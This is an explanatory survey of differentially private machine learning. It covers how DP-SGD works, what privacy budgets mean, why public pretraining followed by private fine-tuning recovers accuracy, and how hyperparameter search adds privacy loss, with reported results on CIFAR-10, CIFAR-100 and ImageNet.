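# Public Pretraining and Private Fine-Tuning: Accuracy Gains in Language and Vision

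## Differential privacy and what it costs in accuracy

Public pretraining with private fine-tuning is a way to build machine-learning models from sensitive data. A developer first trains a model in the ordinary way on public data, such as web pages or internet photographs, then continues training it on sensitive records, such as medical scans or private messages. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result, applies only to the second stage. Since 2021, researchers have reported that models made this way are nearly as accurate as models trained without differential privacy in image classification and several language tasks, where models trained under differential privacy from the start had lagged far behind. Researchers disagree about whether those results would hold for sensitive data that look nothing like the public data, and about whether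 the public data also need protection.

### Why a trained model can give away its data

Training rewards a model for predicting its examples well, and one way to do that is to memorise them. If a company trains a language model on its staff's emails, and one email contains the words "my card number is" followed by sixteen digits, someone who later types those words into the model may get the real digits back. Models do memorise text word for word, and *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2022) gives credit card numbers as an example. Image classifiers leak training data too. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which a well-informed attacker reconstructed training images from one.

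Removing names from the training data would not have protected the card number. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues published in 2006, changes the training procedure and leaves the records as they are.

### The guarantee

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has a single extra record. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, so that the same data can yield different models on different runs. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outcomes,

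Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold whether the extra record is in D or D′. Together, ε and δ are the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger privacy.

If we ignore δ, one person's record can make any outcome at most e^ε times more or less likely than it would have been without that record. This factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. For example, an attacker might initially think there is a 1% chance that a certain person's record was in the training set. After any analysis of the trained model, the attacker can be at most about 2.7% sure at ε = 1 and about 97% sure at ε = 8.

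Taken literally, ε = 8 guarantees little privacy. The bound holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power and any side knowledge, and existing attacks may reveal much less than it allows. But Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advancing Differential Privacy* that the failure of one attack is no evidence about the next. They also judge that many real deployments use budgets that give little meaningful privacy. Even so, ε = 8 is a common setting in research on image models. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8, which they take to cover the range that researchers normally consider.

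The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ε bound. It has to be very small. A procedure that simply published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, with ε = 0, and on a dataset of N records with δ = 1/N it would expose one record on average. Hence the rule of thumb that δ should be below 1/N. (The ImageNet results further on use δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is roughly 1/N for that dataset and so sits right at the edge of the rule.)

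The definition has two consequences for training. Nothing anyone does with the finished model can weaken the guarantee, so the developer can publish it. Privacy loss also adds up, so each further access to the same data uses up more of the privacy budget.

### What counts as one record

Differential privacy protects individual records, and the privacy unit is what counts as one record. If the unit is one email, the guarantee limits what the model can reveal about any single email. It gives much less protection to a person who wrote a thousand emails mentioning the same illness, because removing one leaves 999. If the unit is all of a person's emails, the guarantee compares the model with one trained without any of them, which is the protection most people would expect.

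A guarantee for one record can be much weaker for the person who contributed it. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 1 for one email implies only ε = 10 for ten emails together, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 22,000. According to Cummings and colleagues, the research literature often assumes that each person contributes exactly one data point, which is not true of services that log their users' activity. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, holds 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, so a guarantee for one image is weaker for a patient with several. The accuracy figures below all use a single image as the unit of privacy, and they are not comparable with results that have the same ε but a different unit.

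### DP-SGD, step by step

Neural networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent. The trainer takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to nudge each of the model's parameters so as to reduce the error), nudges them a little, and repeats. DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes this as little as it can:

1. Draw a random batch of about B examples out of N, giving each example the same chance q = B/N of inclusion.
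2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C without turning it.
4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add random Gaussian noise to the sum, with standard deviation σC for every parameter.
6. Divide by B and update the model.
7. Record the privacy cost of the step, and stop when the total reaches the budget.

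In one line, with w for the parameters, η for the step size, gᵢ for the gradient of example i, and ξ for a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per parameter:

w_new = w − η · (1/B) · [ Σᵢ clip_C(gᵢ) + σC·ξ ], where clip_C(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

After clipping, adding or removing any one example changes the sum of gradients by at most C, so noise proportional to C is enough to hide whether that example was included. Without clipping, one example could change the sum by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

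Finally, trainers use a program called a privacy accountant to compute ε from q, σ and the number of steps T. Sander and colleagues found that when σ is above about 2, a good approximation is ε ≈ r² + 2r√ln(1/δ), where r = q√T / (√2·σ). Their best ImageNet run used batches of 32,768 from about 1.28 million images, σ = 2.5 and 18,000 steps. This makes q about 2.6% and r about 0.97, so the approximation gives ε ≈ 8.2, compared with 8 from the accountant.

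The usual calculation of ε assumes that trainers draw each batch at random, independently of the last. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) notes that most software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into consecutive batches, because that is faster. Shuffling has weaker provable guarantees, so if a team shuffled but calculated ε as if it had drawn batches independently, the true ε may be higher than the one it reported.

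### Where the accuracy goes

The noise vector σC·ξ/B has p entries, one per parameter, and the square of each entry averages σ²C²/B². The vector's length is therefore about σC√p/B, which grows with the size of the model. The average of the clipped gradients, which carries the signal, has length at most C regardless of model size.

Measurements match the formula. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, recorded the noise while training one image network at ε = 4 with different batch sizes. With 256 images per batch, σ was 0.88 and the noise had length 5.71. With 4,096 per batch, σ had to rise to 2.49, but the noise length fell to 1.01. Multiplying each length by B/σ gives about 1,660 in both cases, as expected if the only other factor is C√p. With the common choice C = 1, that implies around 2.75 million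 parameters, which is about right for the design. With 256 images per batch, the signal had length 0.33, so the noise was about 17 times as long.

The model can still learn under those conditions because the noise points in a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions. Its component along the true gradient is only about σC/B, which in this example is a few thousandths. The rest of the noise moves the model perpendicular to the gradient. This does harm because the error surface curves, so the error rises when the model moves far enough in enough directions. The trainer therefore has to take smaller steps, and more of them.

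A fixed privacy budget, however, limits the number of training steps. In the approximation above, ε stays constant only if q²T/σ² does, so halving σ to get a cleaner gradient means cutting T to a quarter. Below σ of about 2, ε rises sharply and T has to fall even further. Ordinary training has no such limit and can continue until accuracy stops improving. The limit is also why private training favours very large batches, which dilute the noise but require much more computing. According to Sander and colleagues, one private ImageNet run in 2022 took four days on 32 high-end processors, while ordinary training on the same dataset takes a few hours on the same machines.

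Clipping also reduces accuracy, by biasing the gradient. If one unusual example has gradient +10 on a parameter and five typical examples have −1 each, the true sum is +5. Clipping each gradient to length 1 changes the sum to −4, so the model moves the wrong way because the unusual example has lost most of its influence. A larger clipping threshold C reduces this bias but increases the noise proportionally. De and colleagues note that a wide range of small values of C works about equally well if the step size is rescaled, and infer that the noise probably matters more than the bias.

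DP-SGD can't avoid the accuracy loss by using very little noise without weakening its worst-case privacy. Ertan and van Dijk proved that in a single pass over shuffled data with M updates, either the noise level σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the privacy leakage against a worst-case attacker is at least a certain size. For M = 1,000 the threshold is about 0.27. Below it, such an attacker can tell whether a given record was in the data with false-alarm and miss rates both under 28%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The noise levels in actual use are well above this threshold, ranging from about 0.9 to 2.5 in the runs described earlier, so the theorem doesn't settle whether DP-SGD can be more accurate than it is today.

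### How accurate is private training from scratch?

The two main benchmarks have been the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 classes such as cats and trucks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Neither dataset is obviously sensitive, but Mokhtari and colleagues keep both as benchmarks for training from scratch (from random starting weights, with no public data) because they make it easy to see how far private training lags behind non-private training.

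In 2022, De and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and 56.8% at ε = 1. The same type of network gets more than 95% without privacy, so the private model at ε = 8 makes roughly four times as many mistakes. Their first, plain version scored 50.8% on held-out images at ε = 8. A series of changes raised this to 79.7%, including much larger batches and averaging the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image before clipping. Their ε does not include the privacy loss from this tuning, which they did on the same data.

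Later DP-SGD runs on CIFAR-10 have not clearly moved past theirs. Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025), in *DP-MicroAdam*, and *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) both include DP-SGD as a comparison for a new method:

| DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues, 2022 | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues, November 2025 | 52.4% | 62.0% | 71.0% |
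| *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent*, July 2026 | 65.7% | 72.7% | 80.4% |

At the same ε, accuracy varies by ten points depending on the training recipe. Helena Klause and colleagues did slightly better than all of these in 2022, reaching 82.5% at ε = 8 by adding an extra normalisation layer to the recipe of De's team. That was still the highest from-scratch figure in Bao and Bindschaedler's 2025 survey, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*. They also re-ran eleven techniques from recent papers, and only seven kept their full advantage on other datasets or networks. Claimed gains of a point or two therefore deserve some suspicion.

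*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, July 2026) reported 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4. These results are not directly comparable with the other figures because the method protects the images but treats the labels as public. This guarantee is weaker, though it may suit some uses.

ImageNet is much harder. De and colleagues got 32.4% at ε = 8 in 2022, counting only the model's first guess. Later that year, Sander and colleagues raised this to 39.2%, largely by finding a way to search for good settings at small batch sizes, which takes little compute, before doing one compute-intensive run. Both groups used a variant of ResNet-50, a standard network that gets about 76% on ImageNet without privacy. Newer networks trained without privacy pass 80% with no other data.

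After that, accuracy on ImageNet from scratch barely improved in the three years to the end of 2025, staying at around half of what an ordinary network reaches. *DiSK* (2024), which filters the noisy gradients to recover more of the signal, reached 36.9% in October 2024. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% in November 2025 with a smaller network and little tuning, and still cited 39.2% as the state of the art.

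Sander and colleagues found that doubling the private dataset, with well-chosen settings, both halves ε and improves accuracy, because each record then makes up a smaller share of the training data. Google has enough data and computing power to train even large language models entirely under differential privacy, but a hospital with 50,000 scans lacks both.

A small private dataset can adjust a model that has already learned something about images, and even very crude pretraining helps. Tang and colleagues pretrained a network on randomly generated images and no photographs, then trained it on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy. Bao and Bindschaedler list its accuracy as 72.3% at ε = 1, about fifteen points above what De's team got starting from random weights.

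## How public pretraining and private fine-tuning work together

Tang's team used random images the way most developers use photographs or web text. They gave the network a start that cost no privacy, then spent the whole privacy budget on adjusting it. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on public data, with no clipping, no noise and no limit on the number of steps.
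2. Replace the final layer. An image classifier first converts a picture into a few hundred numbers, called features, and its final layer converts those into one score per class. A network pretrained on ImageNet has 1,000 scores, so a developer with ten kinds of scan removes that layer and attaches a new one with ten.
3. Choose which weights to train. The rest stay fixed at their pretrained values.
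4. Run DP-SGD on the sensitive data, computing, clipping and adding noise to the gradient of the trainable weights only.
5. Release the whole model, fixed and trained weights together.

Language models often keep their final layer because a developer can phrase a task, such as judging a film review, as predicting the next word.

Public pretraining matters so much because private training is limited to relatively few steps. De and colleagues pretrained one network on ImageNet for 240,000 steps of 1,024 images each. When they trained privately on CIFAR-10 from scratch at ε = 8, with batches of 4,096, about 2,500 steps gave the best accuracy. Pretraining can therefore give a network roughly a hundred times as many steps, without added noise.

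### Whose data the guarantee covers

The finished model's ε covers only the records in the sensitive dataset used for fine-tuning. Differential privacy here compares models trained on two versions of that dataset that differ in one record, with the same public data in both cases. It does not limit how much the model changes when a public record changes. The guarantee protects a patient whose scan is in the sensitive dataset, but not someone whose blog post is in the public data, and the released model may repeat that post word for word. A person with records in both has protection only for the ones in the sensitive dataset.

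If the same scan is in both D and P, the guarantee still holds formally but gives that scan little protection, because the model may have memorised it before private fine-tuning. For this reason, De's team removed exact and near duplicates of ImageNet images from their pretraining data before fine-tuning on ImageNet. In an earlier version, they had mistakenly removed only duplicates of the validation images, so they had to repeat the experiments.

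### Noise on nine million weights and on five thousand

The noise in each DP-SGD step has a length of about σC√p/B, where p is now the number of trainable weights. As an illustration, with values not taken from any experiment, let σ = 3, C = 1 and B = 4,096.

- Training all of a network's 9 million weights: 3 × 3,000 / 4,096 ≈ 2.2
- Training only a final layer of 5,120 weights (512 features × 10 classes): 3 × 71.6 / 4,096 ≈ 0.05

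The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1, and is usually much shorter because the examples' gradients partly cancel out. When all the weights are trained, the noise is more than twice as long as that maximum. When only the final layer is trained, even an average of length 0.2 would be four times as long as the noise.

De's team got almost all their best fine-tuning results by training every layer, although the reasoning above implies that a developer should always train only the final one. ImageNet was the exception. They fine-tuned a network with about 36 million weights on CIFAR-10 after pretraining it on ImageNet. At ε = 8, it reached 96.6% accuracy when they trained all layers and 94.2% when they trained only the final one. At ε = 1, the figures were 94.8% and 93.1%.

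The length of the noise vector is a poor guide to how much the noise hurts training. Its component along the true gradient is only about σC/B, or 0.0007 in the example, whether the developer trains 5,120 weights or 9 million. The harm from the rest of the noise depends on the error surface, and pretraining changes where on that surface the model starts.

### Which weights to train

Training only the final layer, or linear probing, limits the model to whatever the pretrained features can distinguish. Training everything lets the features adapt but exposes all of them to noise. There are also choices in between. Cattan, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search*, kept the recipe of De's team and changed one thing: they trained only the first and last layers. These are the results on CIFAR-100, which has 100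 classes, after pretraining on ImageNet:

| Weights trained | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer (De and colleagues) | 70.3% | 73.9% | 76.1% | 77.6% |
| First and last layers (Cattan and colleagues) | 73.7% | 77.9% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| All layers (De and colleagues) | 67.4% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

As ε rises and the noise falls, training all layers overtakes training only the final layer, and its lead grows. Training the first and last layers is ahead throughout, by 3.2 points over all layers at ε = 2 but only 0.3 at ε = 8. (Cattan and colleagues list 70.3% for all layers at ε = 1, but in De's table that figure belongs to the final layer.) They describe the gain as consistent, which slightly overstates it, since on CIFAR-10 their method ties with training all layers at ε = 4 and does worse at ε = 8, with 96.4% against 96.7%. They suspect that the method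 works because it keeps the noise vector short while adjusting both the most general and the most task-specific features, but they had not tested this. They also tried only one pretrained network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the first and last layers may not be the right choice in other settings.

Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, worked out why the best choice should depend on the noise. They analysed a small network with two linear layers, where the first layer stands for the pretrained features and the second for a new final layer with k weights. Each input is a list of d numbers. After long training, their upper bounds on the expected error are:

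- final layer only: γ + kσ²
- both layers: σ² · [(1 + d)·‖XᵀY‖ + d] / c

Here γ is the smallest error that any final layer could reach on the fixed features, ‖XᵀY‖ measures how strongly the inputs X predict the targets Y, and c is a convergence speed that falls as σ rises. With fixed features the error can't drop below γ, but noise enters only through k weights. Training both layers replaces γ with a noise term that grows with d. The formulas therefore favour training only the final layer when the features are good and the noise is heavy, and training both layers when the features are poor and the noise is light. Both formulas are upper bounds, so they can't prove that one method beats the other, as Ke and colleagues acknowledge.

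Their experiments do follow the predicted order. They also tried a mixed strategy, training the final layer for half the time and then all layers for the other half. This is what happened when they fine-tuned ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10:

| Noise level σ | Final layer | Final layer, then all | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no privacy) | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
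| 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |

The batches had only 64 images. At the same σ, this makes the noise 64 times as strong as it would be with 4,096 images, so the ranking is more informative than the accuracies. The mixed strategy also produced the 72.3% that Tang's team reached after pretraining on random images, compared with 61.2% from training only the final layer and 69.1% from training all layers.

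ImageNet, the exception in De's results, is harder to interpret. After pretraining on a private Google collection of 300 million images, their networks did slightly better on ImageNet when they trained only the final layer. They made that comparison with batches of 1,024 images, but used batches of 262,144 for their best ImageNet results. Batches that large were practical because the features were fixed, so they had to compute them only once for each image. They didn't report training all layers with batches of that size, so it isn't clear whether training only the final layer would still have worked better.

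More recent work uses measurements to choose which weights to fine-tune. In image generation, developers usually fine-tune the attention layers, as they do in non-private training. These layers relate parts of an image to each other and to the prompt. *DP-SAPF* (2026) reports that leaving out the network's middle attention layer improved private results substantially. Its method picks individual weight matrices whose gradients are strong relative to the noise. For language models, *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found good results from full fine-tuning and from LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the fixed weights.

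### Why public data help more under privacy

Pretraining improves private models far more than ordinary ones. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* with a task in which a model writes descriptions from table entries. BLEU scores the descriptions from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human-written texts. Without privacy, starting from the pretrained language model GPT-2 raised the score from 65.7 to 69.5. With private training at ε = 8, it raised the score from 24.3 to 63.2, a gain about ten times as large. If pretraining helped only by supplying useful features, one would expect the two gains to be closer.

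Their explanation concerns the shape of the error surface, which they picture as a landscape of valleys, or basins, of different depths. In the first phase of training, the optimizer has to get into a good valley, and in the second it has to descend to the bottom. At random starting weights, the gradient may point only weakly towards the best valley, so noise can easily push the model into a worse one. Inside a valley, the surface is roughly bowl-shaped, and noisy steps can still get close to the bottom. Public data that differ somewhat from the private data may be good enough for choosing the valley, but finding its lowest point takes data from the task itself.

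To prove that public data can make this much difference, Ganesh and colleagues built a two-part task. For a whole number p, the algorithm must estimate the average of vectors with p⁴ entries, and then the average of vectors with p entries. The second part counts only once the first answer is roughly right, but then it has p times the weight. The algorithm has p public examples and p² private ones, and must satisfy differential privacy with ε = 1.

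Ignoring constants, the unavoidable error in estimating an average from n examples is 1/n without privacy, however long the vectors are. Privacy adds a term equal to the length of the vector divided by ε²n². The errors are then roughly:

| Data used | First part (p⁴ entries) | Second part (p entries, counted p times) |
|---|---|---|
| p public examples | 1/p | p × 1/p = 1 |
| p² private examples | p⁴/p⁴ + 1/p² ≈ 1 | p × (p/p⁴ + 1/p²) ≈ 1/p |

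An algorithm that uses only the public examples fails on the second part, and one that uses only the private examples fails on the first. Running ordinary gradient descent on the public examples and then DP-SGD on the private ones reduces the total error to about 1/p. Ganesh and colleagues also built a version in which the public examples contain no information about the second part. In that version, no amount of public data is enough on its own, but pretraining on it works as well as before.

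The word "necessary" in their title overstates this result. They acknowledge that an algorithm could solve the original version using just one of the two datasets if it had p² public examples or p⁵ private ones. They also prove the same gap for a surface with a single bowl-shaped valley, provided the weights must stay within a bounded region. The constructed task therefore shows that a little public data can replace a great deal of private data when part of the problem has very many dimensions, but it isn't evidence that valleys are the reason.

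The case for valleys has to rest on the experiments. In one, Ganesh and colleagues treated 2,000 CIFAR-10 images as public and 58,000 as private. They split 200 passes over the public images between the periods before and after private training, and varied the split. Accuracy was highest when all 200 came before. The same happened with 20,000 public images from CINIC-10, although that dataset is closely related to CIFAR-10 and has the same ten classes. Extra passes over a small public set at the end might overfit the model to it, which could also explain these results.

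A cleaner test used no public data. It trained models privately on CIFAR-10 with less noise in either the first or the last pass over the data, keeping the total ε the same. Reducing noise at the start gave 54.0% accuracy, against 52.0% for reducing it at the end, at ε = 8. At ε = 1 the figures were 46.7% and 46.3%, a difference about the size of the error bars. Earlier research on convex problems had found the opposite, that reducing noise at the end is better. The result supports the two-phase account, though the effect is small compared with the gains from pretraining.

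They also trained three speech-recognition models on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. The first was trained without privacy on all the data, the second was trained privately from scratch on 90% of it, and the third was pretrained on the other 10% before private fine-tuning. The pretrained model's weights ended up 671 units from the non-private model's, while the weights of the model trained from scratch ended up 1,738 units away. When they plotted the error on a flat slice through all three models, a ridge of higher error separated the model trained from scratch from the other two. The weights span millions of dimensions, so there could be a path around the ridge outside that slice. The public 10% also came from the same collection as the private data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the two differ.

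Pretraining also cut the number of private steps needed in that experiment from 20,000 to 1,000. Since ε depends roughly on √T/σ at a fixed batch size, this 20-fold reduction allows about 4.5 times less noise per step for the same privacy budget.

All of this assumes that the public data lead to a region that suits the private task. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that, for a simple network, the error of private fine-tuning rises as the public and private features diverge. If they diverge far enough, training from scratch can do better.

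### Gradients that occupy few directions

Classical theory made the success of private fine-tuning on large models look surprising. For convex problems, whose loss surface is a single bowl-shaped valley, the worst-case extra error from private training grows in proportion to √d/(εn), with d weights and n records. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this error need not grow with d if the gradient stays mostly within a few directions.

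They define G_k as a bound on the length of whatever part of the gradient lies outside the best k directions. G_0 is then a bound on the whole gradient. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as G_0·k^(−c) for some c above ½, the extra error is at most proportional to

(√ln(1/δ) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c))

which doesn't contain d. A direction along which the gradient is always close to zero is one along which the error hardly changes. Noise can push the model a long way in such a direction and do little damage.

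To test whether real fine-tuning behaves this way, Li and colleagues took DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, and trained about 7 million of its weights to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At ε = 8 it reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They recorded the gradient, before noise, at each of 2,000 steps and found the directions that accounted for most of it. Then they repeated the private training, keeping only the part of the gradient along the top 100 directions while still adding noise to all 7 million weights. The model was as accurate as in the first private run.

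This would explain how De's team could train 36 million weights and gain accuracy, but the evidence is limited. The theorem covers convex problems, and training a neural network isn't one. Li and colleagues tested one model on one task, and say they haven't fully checked that the gradient shrinks outside the main directions as fast as the theorem requires. They also mention earlier work that found gradients concentrated in a few directions in image networks during ordinary training. If that holds for networks trained from scratch, this concentration can't be the whole reason pretraining helps. The model's starting point must then matter too, and Ganesh and colleagues try to explain its role.

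### What the stated ε leaves out

The ε in a paper on private fine-tuning usually measures the privacy loss from one training run. Before that run, researchers try many settings, or hyperparameters, including the step size, the noise level and which layers to train. If they compare those settings on the private data, the comparison adds to the privacy loss. De's team left this loss out of their ε because they wanted thorough searches that would show how the settings affect accuracy. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* that counting a single run is still common practice.

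A step size chosen using private data can reveal information about the people in that data. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial data points and searched for the best value of its one setting, which controls how heavily errors count. When they added eight outliers and searched again, the best value was around 8, whereas without the outliers, raising the setting reduced accuracy. Anyone who saw the chosen setting could guess whether the outliers were in the data. They constructed the example to show this leak, and their search had no privacy protection, unlike a search that uses DP-SGD for every run.

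The simplest way to account for the search is to add up the privacy losses of its runs. If each run satisfies ε with δ = 0, the total for m runs is at most mε, and Papernot and Steinke show that the worst-case total is exactly mε even if the developer publishes only the best model. For DP-SGD, the total grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to √m. For example, the approximation in the previous section gives a total ε of about 5.4 for 25 runs at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ each, which is well below 25 but still large.

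Choosing the number of runs at random greatly reduces the privacy loss from the search. The developer draws a number K from a suitable distribution, runs DP-SGD K times with randomly chosen settings, and publishes only the best model. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that if K follows a geometric distribution and each run is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the whole search is 3ε-differentially private. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to 2ε with a different distribution and extended the analysis to DP-SGD. Randomness helps because a poor best result from a fixed number of runs reveals that every run went badly, and the small amounts of information leaked by each run accumulate. If the number is random and kept secret, a poor result may only mean that there were few runs.

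The method has practical drawbacks. Under the distributions with the strongest guarantees, the most likely number of runs is one, so the developer may try very few settings. The developer also has to pick settings independently of earlier results, although Bao and Bindschaedler describe a framework, DP-HyPO, that lets the search adapt to them. *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) extends private search to guarantees whose strength depends on the result.

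Xiang and colleagues asked whether the search really has two or three times the privacy loss of a single run. It can for private algorithms in general, and they constructed one whose privacy loss almost matches the general bound. For DP-SGD, they simulated attackers who try to tell from the published model whether a given record was in the data. The search leaked hardly more than a single run to the most realistic attacker, and the leakage measured with even the strongest attacker was far below the general bound. They also proved a tighter bound for DP-SGD that holds against any attacker.

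Other researchers make the hyperparameter search smaller. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, search on a random subset of the sensitive data and extrapolate the best settings to the full dataset, which lowers both ε and the amount of computation. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) gives rules for carrying settings over from small trial runs to a large model. Applying the rules adds no privacy loss because they don't involve the private data, but trial runs on private data still count towards the total. Searching on public data also adds no privacy loss, though the best settings there may not be the best ones for the private task.

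Comparing the finished models uses much less of the privacy budget than training them. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) estimates that publishing an accuracy score with a small amount of noise uses an ε of about 0.0011, compared with 1 for each training run.

Papernot and Steinke recommend that researchers who can't fit the search into their privacy budget report the privacy loss both for the final run alone and with the search included. The CIFAR-100 results of Cattan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much accuracy the search can take away. Suppose a developer wants a total of ε = 4 and the search doubles the privacy loss of a single run. Each run then has to use ε = 2, and accuracy falls from 81.0% to 77.9%, about as much as Cattan and colleagues had gained at ε = 2 by choosing better layers.

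## The accuracy reported in image classification

Image classification provides the strongest evidence that public pretraining nearly closes the accuracy gap. At ε = 8, private fine-tuning accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 73% in 2016 to 98.9% in 2022. On ImageNet, at similar privacy budgets, it rose from 47.9% in early 2022 to 88.5% in August 2023.

### First results, 2016 to early 2022

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), the paper that introduced DP-SGD, also tested public pretraining. The researchers trained a small network on CIFAR-100, which they treated as public. CIFAR-100 is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has different images and classes. They froze the two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, and used DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 to retrain the final layer and one or both of the layers just before it. Accuracy was 67% at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at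 ε = 8.

The same pretrained network got about 80% without privacy. The same network design reached 86% when trained without privacy on CIFAR-10 alone, and the best networks of the time reached 96.5%. The private model at ε = 8 was 7, 13 and more than 23 points behind these results, respectively.

In 2020, deep networks trained privately from scratch were still less accurate than a much older approach. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) computed features with a fixed cascade of wavelet filters, which are not learned from data. They trained a small classifier on those features with DP-SGD and got 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. The best private deep network they knew of had reached 66.2% at ε = 7.53.

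"Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)" reports two ways to beat its own baseline, which uses handcrafted features. A deep network did so with about ten times as much private data, but using public data worked far better. A model using features learned from ImageNet photographs, without their labels, reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.

Their explanation is that when the step size is small, training with noise progresses about as fast as training without it, so the private model's accuracy depends on how far ordinary training would get in the same few small steps. Good features let ordinary training get much further. But even without privacy, a linear classifier on the features from the fixed formula reached only about 71% accuracy.

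Private training on ImageNet still gave low accuracy. Kurakin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, reported that using DP-SGD in the usual training recipe without other changes gave near-zero accuracy at any reasonable ε. With some tuning, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 6.9% at ε = 13.2. In the same set of runs, it passed 45% only when the noise was so low that ε was about ten million, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

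They then pretrained the network on Places-365, a public dataset of 1.8 million scene photographs, and reached 47.9% at ε = 10. They reported 75% for the same network without privacy, although their table of non-private runs from scratch lists 70.8% for ResNet-18 and 75.3% for the larger ResNet-50. With either ResNet-18 figure, the private model was more than 20 points behind. They also advised using smaller networks, because ResNet-18 had beaten ResNet-50 at low ε, but later results contradicted this advice within a few months.

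### The recipe of De's team

De and colleagues began by improving DP-SGD itself. The rise from 50.8% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10, from scratch at ε = 8, came from five changes to a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a standard image network with extra-wide layers. They added the changes one at a time, and the figures give the held-out accuracy after each:

- **Group normalization, 66.3%.** Most image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each image's intermediate values by averages over the whole batch. Every image then affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping gradients one by one no longer limits its influence. Group normalization takes the averages within a single image.
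- **Batches of 4,096 images instead of 256, 70.0%.**
- **Weight standardization, 71.2%.** This rescales the weights that feed into each unit to a common mean and spread.
- **Averaging gradients over 16 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, 78.4%.** Ordinary training uses one altered copy per image at each step. Under DP-SGD this lowered accuracy, probably because it makes the gradients more variable. Clipping a separate gradient for each copy would have added to the privacy loss with every copy. De's team averaged first and clipped afterwards, so an image still contributed one gradient of length at most C.
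- **Parameter averaging, 79.7%.** The final model is a running average of the weights from successive steps. It uses up no privacy budget, because the guarantee already covers every intermediate model.

Next they fine-tuned pretrained networks. For CIFAR-10, they pretrained their 36-million-weight Wide-ResNet on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then trained all its layers with the 16 altered copies per image. For ImageNet, they needed a bigger public set and used JFT-300M and JFT-4B, internal Google collections of 300 million and 4 billion labelled images. Their best ImageNet network was NFNet-F3, which has 255 million weights and was designed to work without batch normalization. They trained only its final layer, for 1,000 steps of 262,144 images, without altered copies.

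| Private data | Public data and network | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, Wide-ResNet | – | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% | – |
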